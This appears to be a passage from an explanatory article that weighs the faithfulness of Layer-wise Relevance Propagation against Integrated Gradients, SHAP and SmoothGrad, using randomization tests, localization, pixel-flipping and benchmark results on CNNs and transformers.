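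Skip connections preserve even more of the original output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of the residual network ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. As a faithful explanation should, the LRP heatmap hardly changed in the part that came through the skip connection but changed a lot in the part that came through the randomized layer.

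These are good reasons not to rank methods by their SSIM scores, though Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check. But these reasons don't refute the evidence against z+, because the comparison of cat and spaniel heatmaps and the cosine test both used a trained network with its weights intact. Shared blank areas can explain why two classes get similar heatmaps, but not why the heatmaps are almost identical. Guided Backprop's success in the covering test is also a problem for LRP's defenders, because it suggests that a method can do well there while largely ignoring the last layer.

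### Mixing the rules

LRP researchers already knew that using the α-β rule in every layer tends to highlight similar features whichever class is being explained. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges this and tests the mixture of rules that many researchers had adopted, which uses LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output and the α-β rule in the convolutional layers. Some versions add a "flat" rule at the input, which divides relevance equally.

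They measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside a box around the object and compared it with the share that would fall there if relevance were spread evenly over the image. A score of 2 means the box contained twice as much as it would under an even spread. They used about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, where one picture often contains several kinds of object, and 50,000 from ImageNet, where each picture has one labelled class.

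| Method | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed rules, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Mixed rules, α = 1 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.94 | 1.64 |
| z+ throughout | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Even spread | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Pascal VOC results matter more here, because a method that highlights every object loses points when only one of them is the target. Using z+ throughout does worse there than LRP-0, and both mixtures do better than either. On ImageNet, the better mixture's advantage over Guided Backprop depends on giving extra weight to small objects. Without that weighting, the mixture puts 71.4% of its positive relevance inside the box, compared with 71.0% for Guided Backprop.

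Localization is also an imperfect measure of explanation, because a heatmap that correctly showed a classifier's reliance on a copyright tag would score badly. Kohlbrenner and colleagues partly address this by showing that covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background did.

Sixt and colleagues also tested these mixtures. On VGG-16, the heatmaps responded to randomized weights, but mostly by becoming stronger or weaker in different areas. The fine detail within each area stayed the same because the mixtures still used z+ or a similar rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and Landgraf compare this to adjusting a fixed picture on a coarse grid, such as 8 by 8. Such a heatmap can show roughly where the network found the cat, but the whiskers and fur pattern it shows may not reflect what the later convolutional layers used.

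On ResNet-50, even the coarse improvement largely disappeared. The network has only one fully connected layer, and the averaging step just before it passes the same gradient back to every position in the image. Almost all of the propagation then happens in convolutional layers, where the α-β rule makes the scores converge.

### The choice of γ

Montavon's recipe uses LRP-γ in the lower layers. Sixt and colleagues did not include LRP-γ in their convergence tests, and their theorem doesn't cover it because it keeps some negative shares at any finite γ. But the lack of a proof against Montavon's method isn't evidence that it keeps enough information about the class.

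Binder and colleagues randomized the upper part of VGG-16 and explained the resulting network using LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-γ in the convolutional ones, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01. Many of the same outlines remained in the heatmaps. They argue that this reflects what the lower layers respond to, and show that a heatmap of those layers' activations has a similar pattern. The argument is reasonable, but a few pictures aren't enough to establish how much of the similarity is justified.

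The answer probably depends on γ. In their work on value bounds, Binder and colleagues call γ = 1000 appropriate for SwinV2-Tiny. A value that large makes the rule nearly identical to z+, so it may share much of z+'s insensitivity to the class being explained.

Binder and colleagues say that the α-β rule's weight-independent bounds explain why LRP reacts so little to randomized weights, but a limit on the size of the scores doesn't determine which pixels receive them. The rank-one result explains more because it concerns the heatmap's pattern.

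Binder and colleagues also measured stability on 1,000 ImageNet images. They made two sets of altered copies of each image, averaged the heatmaps within each set, and measured the distance between the two averages. With 25 colour-altered copies per set on ResNet-50, the typical distance for sensitivity analysis was about 1,250 times that for z+. Most of that gap came from the scale of the scores, and rescaling the averages reduced the ratio to 2.1. On SwinV2-Tiny, by contrast, the distance for sensitivity analysis was 0.4 times that for LRP-γ with γ = 1000.

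The authors do not claim that LRP is better in general. Stability would be weak evidence for this anyway, because a z+ heatmap that hardly depends on the later layers will be stable partly for that reason.

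## How does the claim stand against Integrated Gradients, SHAP and later benchmarks?

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are stronger alternatives to propagation than the plain gradient. Both conserve the output, so Montavon's complaint that gradients describe the output's slope instead of its value doesn't apply to them.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input x̃ to the actual input x. On a straight path, feature i gets the score

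Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∇f(x̃ + t(x − x̃))]ᵢ dt

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x̃), which is f(x) if the reference is a root point. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points.

Samek and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients equals gradient × input in a ReLU network without biases if the path starts at zero. Shrinking the whole input shrinks every neuron's sum by the same factor, so the same neurons stay active along the whole path and the gradient never changes. Averaging the gradients along the path therefore doesn't reduce their noise. For the maximum of two numbers at (1, 0.9), Integrated Gradients assigns 1 to the first number and 0 to the second.

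In our example, a slightly different starting point changes this. If the path starts at (0, 0.05), x₂ is the larger input for the first third of the path, and the scores become (0.67, 0.28). If it starts at (0.05, 0), the scores are (0.95, 0). Averaging the two results gives (0.81, 0.14). Samek and colleagues do something similar in their experiments, taking five steps from each of five random points near zero.

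SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, also softens the jump. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, it gives a gradient of (0.76, 0.24) at (1, 0.9). Its scores don't have to add up to the output, even when multiplied by the input.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the d input features, and v(S) is the network's output when only the features in the set S are present:

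φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − 1 − |S|)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The resulting scores are the only ones that add up to the total, treat interchangeable features equally, give zero to a feature that never changes the payoff, and are linear in the payoff.

The Shapley values for the maximum of two numbers are (0.55, 0.45) no matter how the network is wired, but the z+ rule gives these values only for the symmetric network.

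Shapley values do depend on the value that replaces an absent feature. The values above use 0. With 0.95 instead, x₂ gets a Shapley value of 0, because its actual value of 0.9 is smaller than the replacement and never changes the maximum.

The bigger problem is the amount of computation, since twenty features already have more than a million subsets and VGG-16 takes in 50,176 pixels. SHAP is a family of methods that approximate Shapley values. One of them, KernelSHAP, evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the results. Another, Deep SHAP, passes contributions backward through the network with rules based on DeepLIFT, so it is also a propagation method.

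LRP has weaker formal guarantees than Integrated Gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists nine axioms and finds that Integrated Gradients satisfies seven outright. LRP satisfies three outright and another three only under conditions, such as a particular rule or architecture.

However, good axioms don't guarantee faithful scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested 116 features extracted from a language model by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking activations into simpler patterns. The test changed each feature's strength and compared the effect with the feature's attribution score. In the tests on a multilayer network, SHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the size of the effects and no significant correlation with their direction. Integrated Gradients did about the same. These results don't settle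 anything about LRP.

### The 2021 comparison

Samek, Montavon and their colleagues compared three methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50: LRP with mixed rules, smoothed Integrated Gradients, and occlusion, which covers one 32 × 32 patch at a time and records how far the score falls. They measured faithfulness by pixel-flipping, filling in each removed pixel from its surroundings. They also measured each method's speed and the JPEG file size of its heatmaps, on the theory that simpler heatmaps are easier for people to read.

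| | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size in bytes, VGG-16 | 698 | 5,795 | 1,828 |
| File size in bytes, ResNet-50 | 694 | 5,978 | 2,928 |
| Explanations per second, VGG-16 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 204.1 |
| Explanations per second, ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 188.7 |

LRP's speed is an advantage for anyone who needs to explain a whole dataset. It is faster than Integrated Gradients mainly because the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients needs 25 evaluations per image. The heatmaps' file sizes are much weaker evidence for LRP. A completely uniform heatmap would have the smallest file, and occlusion easily beats LRP on this measure.

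In the pixel-flipping test, all three methods did much better than removing pixels at random. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which Samek and colleagues attribute to VGG-16's more explicit structure. But Integrated Gradients lowered the score by far the fastest at first, and then its curve levelled off.

### When is a fast drop a good sign?

Samek and colleagues don't count this early drop in Integrated Gradients' favour. They show a picture of a dog that lost most of its score after 10% of its pixels were removed, although it still looked almost intact. In their view, removing those pixels created an adversarial example, because Integrated Gradients had identified the pixels the network was most sensitive to rather than the whole pattern that made it recognise a dog.

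In their 2018 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues tested explanations with pixel-flipping. They blacked out 4 × 4 patches of MNIST digits, highest-scoring first, and treated a sharper drop in the network's output as a better result. They attributed LRP's win to its negative scores, which mark evidence against the digit. Pixel-flipping removes that evidence last, so it stays in the image and pushes the output down further.

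The two results should arguably be treated differently. The tutorial had already advised keeping altered images close to real data, since a network may behave unreliably on anything else. Removing scattered pixels seems more likely to trigger this than removing whole patches. But one dog picture is weak evidence, and even if a person still sees a dog, the network may have been using the missing pixels. The adversarial reading would be more convincing if a separately trained network's score also stayed high on the altered pictures.

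If that reading is right, it also weakens the tutorial's result. A fast drop could come from exploiting the network's sensitivities, so it isn't enough to show that LRP found the right features.

Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, ran pixel-flipping on VGG-16 with 100 images and stopped after removing 5% of the pixels. Integrated Gradients had a median area of 5.03, slightly worse than the 4.81 for LRP at its best setting. This time Integrated Gradients used ten evaluations from a black image, without the random starting points. Its early advantage in 2021 may therefore have depended on the smoothing from those starting points.

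Samek and colleagues conceded that Integrated Gradients applies to more kinds of network because it needs only a gradient, while LRP needs a suitable sequence of layers and a rule for each. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to the basic operations that software records when it runs a network. It covered 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and audio. This reduces Integrated Gradients' advantage by making LRP easier to apply, but it doesn't guarantee that each rule is the right one.

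### Why transformers needed new rules

Most large language models are transformers, which contain two operations that break the conservation of gradient × input. One is in the attention layer, where the network computes weights from its input and uses them to average other quantities that also depend on the input, so it multiplies two things that both vary. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, gradient × input gives 6 to each factor, for a total of 12 instead of 6. The error in a real attention layer isn't a simple doubling, because the weights come from a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to 1.

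Layer normalization causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the inputs leaves the result unchanged. Apart from learned offsets and a small stabilising constant, the layer's gradient × input scores therefore add up to zero.

In 2022, Ameen Ali, Montavon and four colleagues proposed treating the attention weights and the normalizing factor as constants. This makes the layers linear in everything else and restores conservation. The method, known as CP-LRP, stops the gradient at those points, so it remains close to gradient × input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

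*AttnLRP* goes further and sends relevance through the attention weights as well. It splits the relevance of a product equally between the two factors and uses a Taylor expansion for the softmax. Its developers, who work at Berlin institutes, tested it on the image transformer ViT-B/16 and the language model LLaMA 2. They deleted features from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves. Higher is better:

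| Method | ViT-B/16 | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The ViT results best support Montavon's argument about noise. Switching CP-LRP from LRP-ε to LRP-γ raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, while the new attention rules added only 0.13. KernelSHAP did much better than LRP did without the smoothing from γ. On the language models, the attention rules mattered more.

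### Later tests

In 2026, Zimmermann and colleagues, also mostly from Berlin institutes, compared methods on ViT-B/16 using 565 test images. They tuned each method's settings on separate images and chose the version that best located the object. Lower is better for pixel-flipping, which here covers the first 20% of removals:

| Method | Pixel-flipping area | Relevance inside the object | Seconds per image |
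|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.08 | 41% | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 52% | 1.12 |
| KernelSHAP | 7.50 | 57% | 6.71 |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | 6.97 | 51% | 0.10 |
| LRP-γ | 6.64 | 64% | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 64% | 0.10 |

This result is more credible than most results from researchers testing their own method, because the paper was promoting a new variant of LRP and the existing LRP rules were more faithful than that variant. LRP rules also scored best in the pixel-flipping tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. But the α = 2 rule did about as well as SmoothGrad on the transformer, so propagation alone isn't enough to beat an averaged gradient. KernelSHAP was also at a disadvantage in this test, since it scored only 80 regions per image and gave every pixel in a region the same score.

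Weiqiu You and four colleagues, working outside Berlin at universities in Pennsylvania and Illinois and an institute in Okinawa, tested LRP in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. They used BERT, an older language model, to classify the sentiment of short sentences (SST) and film reviews (IMDB). Their main standard was leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and records the change in the output. They also used deletion curves like those in the AttnLRP experiments.

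| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST / IMDB | Deletion score, SST / IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 / 0.00 | 0.12 / −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 / 1 | 0.78 / 3.14 |

Both versions of LRP clearly beat Integrated Gradients. On the film reviews, removing the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest did less damage than removing those it ranked lowest. Neither version of LRP agreed closely with leave-one-out on the reviews, but leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. For the maximum of two numbers at (1, 0.9), it assigns a relevance of 0.1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because removing either input leaves the maximum at 0.9 or above. Leave-one-out also did worse than both versions of LRP in the word-deletion test.

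The same paper shows that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, equal splitting gives scores of (6, 6, 12) if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and (12, 6, 6) if it multiplies the last two first. Integrated Gradients from zero and Shapley values both give (8, 8, 8) in either order.

To see whether this matters in a trained model, the researchers built two simplified attention networks with the same weights but a different order of multiplication. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, while their Integrated Gradients scores matched perfectly. But the Integrated Gradients scores, though consistent, were inaccurate by the leave-one-out standard, with which they had a correlation of −0.37.

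*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared explanation methods on three models of gene activity in individual cells and found LRP the most faithful on all three. In a related model, replacing the AttnLRP rule with one that holds attention weights fixed barely changed the ranking of genes within a cell. The choice of attention rule may therefore matter less in some applications than the BERT results suggest.

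### What the quality scores reward

Maess, Montavon and their colleagues examined the measures themselves. For a single image, they put each class's heatmap in its own column of a matrix and rescaled each column to sum to 1. They then computed the matrix's singular values (σ₁, σ₂ and so on), which describe how strongly it amplifies different combinations of outputs.

A small σ₁ means that the heatmaps can't amplify noise very much, so they call 1/σ₁ stability. The combined size of all the singular values measures sensitivity, or how much the heatmap can change from class to class. Multiplying the two gives their overall score:

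SSM = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁

The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when every class gets the same heatmap up to scale. Sixt and colleagues found this rank-one collapse with the z+ rule.

For LRP-γ, they also derive a limit on how much the total size of the scores, ignoring signs, can grow in one layer:

1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

Here c is the largest ratio of negative to positive input at any active neuron in the layer. In the network for the maximum of two numbers, the neuron for x₁ − x₂ has c = 0.9 at (1, 0.9). Its scores can grow 19-fold when γ is zero, but only about 2.6-fold when γ is 1. Increasing γ therefore improves stability quickly but reduces sensitivity.

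On VGG-16, the best value of γ was 0.04 when measured by SSM and 0.3 when measured by pixel-flipping. Yet Maess and colleagues use γ = 0.3 as their example of a heatmap that is stable but may not distinguish between classes. Choosing γ by its pixel-flipping score can therefore lead to the weakness that LRP's critics identified.

LRP did not win every comparison either. At their best settings on VGG-16, LRP and SmoothGrad tied on pixel-flipping at 4.81, and SmoothGrad's SSM was slightly higher (1.31 against 1.24). On an 11-layer MNIST network, sampled Shapley values narrowly beat LRP on pixel-flipping, 3.49 to 3.53, while Integrated Gradients scored 4.58 and SmoothGrad 5.10.

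SSM is a limited way to rank methods. Its score could in principle reach about 32 with 1,000 classes, but LRP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored between 1.24 and 1.31 on VGG-16. Maess and colleagues themselves urge caution about drawing general conclusions from any one measure, because the measures disagree on which settings are best.
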